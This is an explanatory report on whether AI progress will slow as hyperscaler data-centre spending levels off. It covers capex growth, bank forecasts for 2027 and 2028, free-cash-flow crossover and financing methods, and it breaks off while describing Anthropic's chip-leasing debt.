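# Will AI progress slow as data-centre spending levels off, and will investment move to robotics and biotechnology?

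## What the claim says and the terms it needs

AI data centres are large buildings, or campuses of buildings, that house the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts of power at roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for real estate and power infrastructure. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets like these. The heaviest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that their combined capex has grown by about 70% a year since 2023. It comes to about $800 billion in 2026.

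The claim is that AI progress will slow when data-centre spending levels off, and that investment will then move to robotics and biotechnology as the next large uses of AI. On this view, spending cannot keep growing at its current rate because it would outgrow the economy that pays for it.

The first part of the claim, that AI progress will slow, assumes that progress depends on spending. Money buys chips, buildings and power equipment, which supply compute, the computing power available to train, study and run AI models. More compute has so far gone with more capable models. If spending levels off, companies add fewer chips each year than they otherwise would have, so compute grows more slowly and, the reasoning goes, so do capabilities. These relationships can change, though, because chips improve, so a dollar buys more compute each year, and researchers find methods that get more out of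 the same chips.

The second half of the claim is about where capital goes. A company that stops raising its data-centre budget may have money for something else, and so may its investors and lenders. But a field can become the next large use of AI without becoming the next large destination for capital. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists biology and robotics among the fields whose models already use some of the world's AI compute, so growth in those fields could fill data centres as easily as draw money away from them.

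Either half of the claim can be true without the other. If investors lose faith in AI and the spending stops for that reason, progress may well slow, but the same investors are unlikely to fund robot makers instead, and the hyperscalers may prefer to pay down debt or return cash to shareholders. Robots could also begin to sell in large numbers while data-centre spending is still climbing, which would make robotics a large use of AI and capital without any slowdown.

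### Growth rate and level

The argument that growth must slow rests on simple arithmetic. If spending starts at $0.8 trillion in 2026 and grows by 70% a year, it reaches $1.4 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $3.9 trillion in 2029 and $6.7 trillion in 2030. Only the United States and China have economies larger than $6 trillion (Jassem, 2026, *Just how big is $6 trillion?*). International Monetary Fund projections, reproduced in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, put 2026 output at $31.8 trillion for the United States and $123.6 trillion for the world. Spending in 2030 would therefore equal about a fifth of American output in 2026, or a twentieth of world output. At the same growth rate, it would exceed 2026 American output by 2033 and 2026 world output by 2036. If both economies grow by 5% a year in money terms, spending would overtake each of them only one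 year later.

So 70% growth has to end, but the arithmetic doesn't show when. It rules out growth at that rate into the late 2030s and is equally consistent with that growth ending in 2027 or in 2031. It also assumes that the economy keeps growing at about its usual pace. Epoch AI allows that compute could continue to grow very fast if AI itself sharply accelerated economic growth.

Slower growth in spending is also different from constant spending, and both differ from a fall. The table shows four spending paths that start at $0.8 trillion in 2026.

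| Path after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Total spent, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 70% a year | $6.7 trillion | $15.1 trillion |
| Growth slows to 20% a year | $1.7 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Spending stays constant | $0.8 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| Spending falls by 10% a year | $0.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

Saturation, the point at which yearly spending stops growing fast, covers every path except 70% growth. Even on the falling path, companies spend another $2.5 trillion on data centres after 2026. People often blur these paths in everyday language. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics expects "some slowdown in data center construction" and then adds that "the level of investment is likely to ease". Spending could still grow during a slowdown but shrinks if its level eases, and these outcomes lead to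 quite different amounts of computing.

How closely AI capabilities would follow spending depends on how much compute the money still buys and how developers use that compute, so the arithmetic alone doesn't settle this either. Explaining both factors requires some terms.

### Money, compute and capability

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. Epoch AI finds that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow has been growing by about 23% a year and their capex by 70%. On those trends, their combined free cash flow reaches zero around the third quarter of 2026. Spending can still rise after that, but the companies then have to draw on savings, borrow or issue shares. They can remain profitable because of depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. A company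 that buys $60 billion of servers with a useful life of six years pays the full amount upfront but deducts only $10 billion a year from its profits.

The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's later GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s by this measure. Real performance can differ because no chip runs at its peak rating continuously.

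The installed base is all the AI chips in operation at a given time, as opposed to those that companies add in a year. Epoch AI estimates it at around 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use. Price-performance is the compute that one dollar of hardware buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so a constant budget buys more compute every year. Lead time is the time between deciding on an investment and having it in use, which is about two years for a one-gigawatt data centre. A company that froze its plans today would therefore keep opening new sites for some time.

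How compute is used matters as much as how much of it there is. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It uses part of its compute to train the models it releases, and part for experiments, which include small trial runs, tests of new methods, producing artificial training data, and training models that are never released. It uses the rest to run models for users, which the industry calls inference.

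OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. They estimate that final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These estimates measure money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in actual computation is probably narrower.

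These uses compete with one another. A developer whose total compute has stopped growing could still train a much larger model by running fewer experiments, but it would test fewer ideas. A rush of new customers can leave less compute for research even while the total grows. Developers also often use chips that other companies paid for. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A developer can increase its compute faster than the world total grows by renting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

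Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a better model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute while new methods halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples. One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, often 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in the time horizon as proportional to growth in compute, which is the simplest mathematical form of the claim that AI progress will slow as data-centre spending levels off.

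### The forecast of 2022

The argument is older than the present boom. Epoch AI credits Carey with an early version in 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, published a detailed version in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. In that paper, *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) began with a finding by OpenAI researchers that the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold each year, and then estimated the cost of that trend.

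Lohn and Musser measured computing work in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day, and it cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed about 3,600 of them, which would cost about $1.65 million if the chips ran at top speed. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the actual cost. For the end of 2021, the trendline gave just over a million petaFLOPS-days for the largest model, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the trend continued, in May 2023 the cost of training a single model would pass the reported $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass the entire output of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that last date would be delayed by only eleven months, to May 2027.

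Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and that the slowdown "may have already begun". GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted for its release date. They also pointed to a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making thousands of processors work together. They thought AI progress would slow rather than stop, and that researchers would turn to narrower, cheaper applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, which took a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips. This earlier prediction resembles the biotechnology half of the claim, but it concerned how researchers would work and did not address investment.

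Lohn and Musser's forecast was literally correct, since training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run listed in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. That is nearly six million petaFLOPS-days, or about 1,600 times GPT-3. On the old trend, training runs would have reached that size in autumn 2022. Part of the apparent break in the trend may also come from the choice of models. Lohn and Musser tracked only record-setting models, whereas Epoch AI counted a broader set of notable models and found growth of about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022 and four- to fivefold afterwards.

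Reading the forecast to mean that rapid scaling was over would still have been a serious mistake. Hyperscaler capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could carry out more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. A later CSET brief again reported that growth in compute for the largest models appeared to be slowing. In the autumn of 2025 many observers called the spending unsustainable, but a year later the five companies' quarterly capex was up by 118%, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

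Extrapolating a trend to a ceiling shows only the latest date at which the trend can break, not how early it will break or what will follow. Even a modest slowdown pushes that date back by years. Epoch AI finds that training costs have in fact risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, costs that started at $4.6 million per run in 2020 would not reach US GDP until about 2033, seven years later than on the original trend. Growth can slow enough to stay below the ceiling and still be fast enough to transform the industry.

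Today's version of the argument starts with spending much closer to the limit set by American output. The 2022 version concerned the cost of one training run, which had about fifteen doublings to go before it reached that limit. Today's version concerns total spending, which Epoch AI expects to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American output. Starting from $0.8 trillion, a little over five doublings would equal the American economy of 2026. A break in the trend within several years is therefore much more likely than it was in 2022, though the year is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects exponential growth in compute and investment to continue to the end of the decade. Its newsletter of May 2026 concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", but sees no reason to expect progress to stop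 suddenly, since constant spending can still enlarge the stock of chips for years.

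## How fast data-centre spending is growing and when forecasters expect it to slow

Data-centre spending has grown faster every year since 2023 and has not begun to level off. 莊 (2026), in *摩根大通示警AI灰犀牛！2027年算力支出恐「斷崖式放緩」*, reproduces figures that Bloomberg compiled from analysts in mid-2026 for the five hyperscalers, including Oracle. The five companies spent a total of $149 billion in 2023, $224 billion in 2024 and $379 billion in 2025, and analysts expected them to spend $758 billion in 2026. Their spending therefore grew by 50% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and was expected to grow by 100% in 2026. The 70% a year that Epoch AI reports is an average over a period when growth was accelerating.

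Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by the four largest spenders at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. The companies have also raised most of the spending forecasts they give investors. Understanding AI's higher growth figure, 118%, covers a group of five companies.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth on the year | 2026 guidance, as of January | 2026 guidance, as of October |
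|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | 84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

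Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and its growth rate is inferred from the four-company total. To meet their guidance, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together need to spend at least $162 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $131 billion in the third. Amazon's fourth-quarter spending can't be calculated by subtracting earlier quarters from its guidance, because the guidance covers only cash purchases, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures include some leased assets.

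### What capex figures include and omit

Capex is only a rough measure of spending on AI data centres, partly because some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, and the rest includes spending on its retail and delivery business. Capex also leaves out much of the computing capacity that companies rent.

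Whether a rented data centre counts as capex depends on the type of lease. A finance lease typically covers most of an asset's useful life, so accountants treat it much like a purchase, and many capex figures include it. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and is not counted. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so a 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's assumed life instead of all of it. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). As a result, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its spending plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026).

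The later cut to $170 billion came because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft's reported capex growth fell from more than 70% in the second quarter to about 30% in the third, partly because of the new accounting and the late deliveries. Reported capex can therefore slow even if a company still plans to build as much. Microsoft also had $329 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started. Meta will own only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Meta's capex excludes its partners' share of the construction cost.

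Totals differ even more because forecasters include different companies. For 2026, guidance adds up to $720–740 billion for four companies. Goldman Sachs puts five companies, including Oracle, at $800 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出* (2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, adds four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) and reaches $957 billion, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. The Swiss bank UBS estimates all AI capex at about $1 trillion, with about 8% of that from neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, another UBS report had put spending by "major technology companies" at more than $600 billion, according to ANI's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion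 in 2027* (2026). Combining the lower figure for 2026 with the higher one for 2027 gives a growth rate that neither report predicts.

Higher prices also raise capex without adding any equipment. In September UBS estimated that spending on memory chips would rise from $71 billion in 2025 to $367 billion in 2026 and $923 billion in 2027, while all other AI capex would fall from $631 billion in 2026 to $525 billion in 2027. On those numbers, memory would account for more than all of the growth in 2027. Ekonomim's *UBS* (2026) attributes the overall increase to memory prices. UBS's figures put memory's share of AI capex at 37% in 2026, which agrees with the 35–40% that Bank of America gave in July, as reported in *美銀依舊看漲AI、點名「這些」等受惠股！2027年雲端AI資本支出衝1.5兆美元* (莊, 2026). The share would reach 64% in 2027, but only if prices continue to climb steeply.

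### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most large banks expect another year of fast growth in 2027 and a sharp slowdown in 2028. A Morgan Stanley report describes this as a shift from hardware towards software, according to ANI's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*. JPMorgan's credit strategists expect the industry's spending to level off, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). Capital Economics expects spending to fall, according to its economist Vicky Redwood, cited in 文's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026). Bank of America has given a growth rate only for 2027, which EconoTimes' *Bank of America Sees Cloud Spending Near $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) reported.

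| Forecaster and date (2026) | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, September | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | +54%, to $1.2 trillion | +12%, to $1.4 trillion | 聯合新聞網 |
| Morgan Stanley, September | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | +61% | +14% | ANI |
| TrendForce, October | Nine US and Chinese companies | +60%, to over $1.5 trillion | none reported | Telecompaper |
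| Bank of America, October | Cloud infrastructure | +37% "possible" | none reported | EconoTimes |
| UBS, November | All AI capex | +40%, to $1.4 trillion | +7%, to $1.5 trillion | Asianet Newsable |
| JPMorgan, November | AI-related capex | nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | roughly level | Bloomberg |
| Capital Economics, reported in November | AI investment | none reported | about −10% | 文 |

The UBS growth rates are calculated from its rounded totals. 文 gives Morgan Stanley's growth rate for 2028 as 12%, but ANI, which quotes directly from the bank's report, gives 14%. Bloomberg rounds Goldman's 54% for 2027 to 50%. *UBS trims HK 2027 GDP growth outlook to 3.5pc* (Feng, 2026) reports that UBS's Hong Kong team forecast in late November that global AI capex would jump by 70% in 2027, while the UBS forecast in the table implies 40%.

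Goldman, Morgan Stanley and UBS expect data-centre spending to grow more slowly in 2028, JPMorgan expects it to stay level and Capital Economics expects it to fall. JPMorgan's long-range estimate is also consistent with level spending. The bank expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which is the same as its forecast for 2027.

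Spending would stay high even under the most pessimistic of these forecasts. If the five hyperscalers spent $1.2 trillion in 2027 then cut back by 10%, they would still spend about $1.1 trillion in 2028, over a third more than in 2026. Capital Economics may expect a deeper downturn in later years, since its "best guess" is that an AI bubble will begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026).

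### How forecasters arrive at these figures

In October the companies gave dollar figures for 2026 but described 2027 only in words. Analysts turn those descriptions into estimates, and the average becomes the consensus. They check it against suppliers' orders and plans. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, talks to all the hyperscalers before it invests in new factories. Bank of America's Vivek Arya therefore treats TSMC's capex plans as a leading indicator, according to *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026). In January, Wells Fargo analysts inferred from TSMC's sales that hyperscaler capex could grow by 49% in 2026, when the consensus was 34%. Wells Fargo's estimate was closer, but actual growth now looks about twice that.

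In July, Brian Nowak's team at Morgan Stanley forecast capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX by estimating how much data-centre capacity each would open and what it would cost, according to 莊 in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元、「這家公司」仍是首選*. The team estimated that one gigawatt would cost about $35 billion with Nvidia's GB200 chips and $49 billion with the later Vera Rubin generation. It expected the five companies to expand from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 117 in 2028. It forecast that capital spending would rise from $308 billion in 2027 to $318 billion in 2028 at Amazon, and from $225 billion to $250 billion at Meta. The team raised its five-company totals for 2027 and 2028 by 9% and 10%, mainly because hardware had become more expensive, so a higher spending forecast can reflect higher prices as well as more computing capacity.

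Forecasters also estimate how much money the companies could raise. *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026) reports two figures for capital spending in 2027, which Goldman's Ryan Hammond calculated in June. His base case of $1.1 trillion assumed that additional investment in AI infrastructure would reach 2–3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms. His upper case of $1.4 trillion combined the hyperscalers' own cash flow with the amount that the market for highly rated corporate bonds could absorb. Neither figure is a hard limit, because the first relies on an analogy with earlier booms and the second leaves out money that companies could raise by selling shares.

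### How well earlier forecasts have done

Analysts have greatly underestimated this boom. Barron's (2026) found that they had raised their consensus estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% from the initial figures across the five hyperscalers, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose by 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion. The increases were 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft.

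The 183% figure overstates how wrong a forecast made one year ahead is likely to be. It gives Oracle the same weight as the much larger Amazon, and it adds up all the revisions since analysts' first estimates for the year. Because fiscal 2027 is not over, it also compares early forecasts with newer ones, which could still turn out too high.

Revisions made within 2026 are a fairer test, and they are still large. According to Edwards, Goldman expected in January that spending would be $539 billion in 2026 and $629 billion in 2027. By September it had raised its 2026 forecast by almost half, to $800 billion, and nearly doubled its 2027 forecast, to $1.2 trillion. Bank of America raised its 2026 forecast from $641 billion to about $1 trillion. In November 2025 UBS forecast that global AI capex would reach $1.3 trillion by 2030, according to El Balad's *بنك أمريكي يتوقع ارتفاع الإنفاق العالمي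 على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2025). UBS now expects spending to pass that level in 2027.

Forecasters have also repeatedly postponed the slowdown. Goldman's January figures implied growth of only 17% in 2027. By mid-2026 the consensus was 22% for that year, followed by 7% in 2028, 2% in 2029 and 1% in 2030. Read noted in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that in July UBS expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. UBS's November forecast, which covers a broader group, raised the growth rate for 2027 to 40% but the rate for 2028 only to 7%. The low growth forecast for later years looks more like a standard assumption than a finding about 2028. The banks also draw on the same guidance and suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

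The forecast slowdown would disappear if Goldman has underestimated 2028 spending by as much as it underestimated 2026 spending in January. Raising its $1.4 trillion forecast for 2028 by the same proportion as it raised its 2026 forecast between January and September gives about $2 trillion. Spending would then grow by roughly two-thirds from its 2027 level of $1.2 trillion, instead of by 12%.

All of these errors were made while spending was rising, however. Forecasters who rely on company guidance will probably be slow to notice a downturn too, and their figures would then be too high. The money has also become harder to raise. To grow by 54% again in 2028, the five companies would have to add about $670 billion to their yearly spending, compared with about $400 billion in 2026, and three of them already spend more cash than they generate. The case for a slowdown by the end of the decade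 rests on the size of these sums rather than on the banks' forecasting record. The banks' choice of 2028 is much less certain, and spending could just as well slow in 2027 or 2030.

### Early signs

Company forecasts for 2027 point to further growth. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects growth in capital spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher memory and storage costs and partly because late deliveries will arrive then, according to 金融界's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长 全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, 35–39% more than their 2026 guidance. Amazon also told investors that AWS revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that it can fund the data centres this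 requires.

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These contracts run over several years, and some cover energy and stock for resale, so they are not a capex forecast, but they would make it hard for Alphabet to cut its spending quickly. Microsoft stresses that it could do so. Hood says it could slow purchases of servers, its largest cost, if demand changed, and could also delay construction.

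Microsoft's long-range plan looks more like steady building than rapid growth. The company intends to expand from about 12 gigawatts of data centres to 38 by 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?*. At Morgan Stanley's cost figures for recent Nvidia chips, adding the required four or five gigawatts a year would come to roughly $200 billion annually, not far above Microsoft's capex in 2026. This estimate excludes replacing old chips, which would raise the total, but includes the full cost of every new site, though Microsoft rents many of its sites.

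The clearest warning of a slowdown so far has come from China. In September Alibaba announced that it would operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it might lower that target and its capital spending, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* (2026). Wu expects the company's investment cycle to last until the first half of 2028. Tencent has also begun to consider how to get more from its AI spending in 2028, and JPMorgan's strategists think such caution may foreshadow the wider slowdown.

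Alibaba's smaller spending plans are weak evidence about demand, though. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s AI Outlook Draws Mixed Analyst Views* reported that Barclays links them to new American restrictions on Chinese companies' access to computing. American hyperscalers don't face the same restrictions. Wu thinks computing power in China may be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and Alibaba's capex in the latest quarter was still 60% higher than a year earlier.

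Investors have become less tolerant of rising budgets. Alphabet's shares fell by 7% in July, the day after it raised its spending plans, and by almost 13% after its third-quarter results, although disappointing revenue contributed to the second fall. JPMorgan expects that in one quarter of late 2027 or early 2028, companies will forecast roughly flat spending for the next quarter. Borrowing may show a change in spending earlier, because companies raise money well before they build. JPMorgan thinks most funds raised in 2027 will pay for data centres in 2028. It expects AI companies to issue $450 billion of highly rated bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. That increase is more consistent with spending levelling off in 2028 than with a steep fall.

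## How the buildout is paid for

Companies can pay for data centres with operating cash flow, cash reserves, bonds, new shares, or loans to a separate company set up for one project. They usually start with operating cash flow, which carries no interest and needs no outside investor's consent, and turn to the other sources when spending exceeds it. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that the hyperscalers' new debt rose from the equivalent of 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

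### What each source costs and who bears the loss

A company that spends its own cash on data centres can't use that money for other things, such as buying back shares. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026. If the data centres earn too little, shareholders bear the loss. Alphabet's reserves are still large, at $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

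A company that issues bonds must pay interest and repay the debt however its data centres perform. Shareholders still lose first, and bondholders lose only if the company can't pay. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Four of the five hyperscalers owe no more than about a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so they could borrow more. The exception is Oracle, whose rating S&P cut in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

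A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but its existing owners are left with a smaller part of future profits. Alphabet arranged an $84.75 billion share sale in June, the largest by any listed company at the time, although FactSet notes that $40 billion of it mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards. Meta followed in October with a plan to raise $97.5 billion (Reuters, *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push*, 2026). Meta sold $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each and $12.5 billion of preferred shares, and may sell up to $60 billion more from 2027.

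Investors in the preferred shares take some of the risk in return for a payment of 6.5% a year. Under Meta's (2026) published terms, each $1,000 preferred share pays this until August 2029 and then converts into between 1.362 and 1.6 ordinary shares, depending on Meta's share price. If the price is then below $625, holders receive 1.6 shares, which are worth less than $1,000. Between $625 and about $734, they receive $1,000 worth of shares. Above about $734, they receive 1.362 shares, which are worth more than $1,000.

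A project company borrows to build or buy one set of assets, then leases them to the company that will use them. The user avoids the upfront cost but owes rent for years. If it stops paying, the lenders can seize the assets, and any company that guaranteed the rent has to cover part of the shortfall. FactSet puts the five hyperscalers' lease-related commitments at about $820 billion, none of which yet counts as debt on their balance sheets. Investment funds make many of the loans to project companies directly, which is called private credit. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $800 billion coming from private credit.

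### The cash-flow crossover

Epoch AI dated the crossover to around the third quarter of 2026 by fitting exponential trends to the hyperscalers' quarterly figures. The figures run from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. The 70% and 23% growth rates come from these trends. Capex here means only cash paid for property and equipment. It excludes new finance leases because they take little cash at signing.

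The crossover date is approximate and ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on where between early 2022 and mid-2023 the cash-flow trend starts. Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year, and adjusting for this seasonal pattern delays the crossover by about a quarter. Epoch AI also extended past trends without modelling whether AI investment would bring in more cash.

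Third-quarter results bear the estimate out, and two companies ran short much sooner than their own trends implied.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Crossover on Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about −$35 billion (estimate) | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | first quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

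Amazon reports free cash flow over twelve months, so its quarterly figure has to be estimated. Amazon (2026) gave an outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September, which some news reports treat as the result for the quarter. The previous results from Amazon (2026) gave an outflow of $7.6 billion for the year to June, so the twelve-month total worsened by about $35 billion in three months. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* reports that Amazon's net purchases of property and equipment came to $77.3 billion in the quarter. Its operating cash flow averaged $42 billion a quarter over the year, which also implies a quarterly outflow of about $35 billion.

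Alphabet's shortfall was partly temporary. During the quarter, it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory as it expanded sales of its own AI chips. Without these, its free cash flow would still have been slightly negative, but over twelve months it was $19.7 billion. Meta (2026) deducts finance lease repayments from free cash flow and Epoch AI does not, so Meta's free cash flow may not quite have turned negative on Epoch AI's measure. Microsoft's surplus was about $10 billion larger than analysts expected, partly because late deliveries held down its spending, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

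Together the four companies spent roughly $28 billion more than they generated. Including Oracle would widen the gap, since its capex reached 174% of its operating cash flow in its last fiscal year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

A gap of this size is easy to cover, but it widens quickly if the trends continue. The table starts with capex and operating cash flow both at $800 billion a year and compares continued 70% growth with Goldman Sachs' forecast of 54% growth followed by 12%.

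| | At the crossover | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, growing by 23% | $800 billion | $984 billion | $1,210 billion |
| Capex, growing by 70% | $800 billion | $1,360 billion | $2,312 billion |
| Outside money needed | none | $376 billion | $1,102 billion |
| Capex at Goldman's growth rates | $800 billion | $1,232 billion | $1,380 billion |
| Outside money needed | none | $248 billion | $170 billion |

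If spending grew 70% a year, outside investors would be paying for almost half of it by the second year. If the companies raised the whole $1.1 trillion with bonds, their share of an investment-grade market the size of 2026's would be 29%, compared with 8% now. With Goldman's growth rates, the need for outside money peaks after a year and then shrinks because operating cash flow starts to catch up. The hyperscalers can probably manage a year or two of heavy borrowing, but they would find it far harder to finance 70% growth until the end of the decade, even before counting dividends and the repayment of old debt.

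### How Anthropic financed its chips and data centres

Frontier developers have much less cash than the hyperscalers, so their access to loans is a harder test of whether finance limits compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

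The largest part of the financing is $34.5 billion of debt for more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

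The debt has three parts, or tranches, and the B lenders are repaid only after the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom, which profits when developers install more TPUs, guarantees the safer A1 and A2 tranches.

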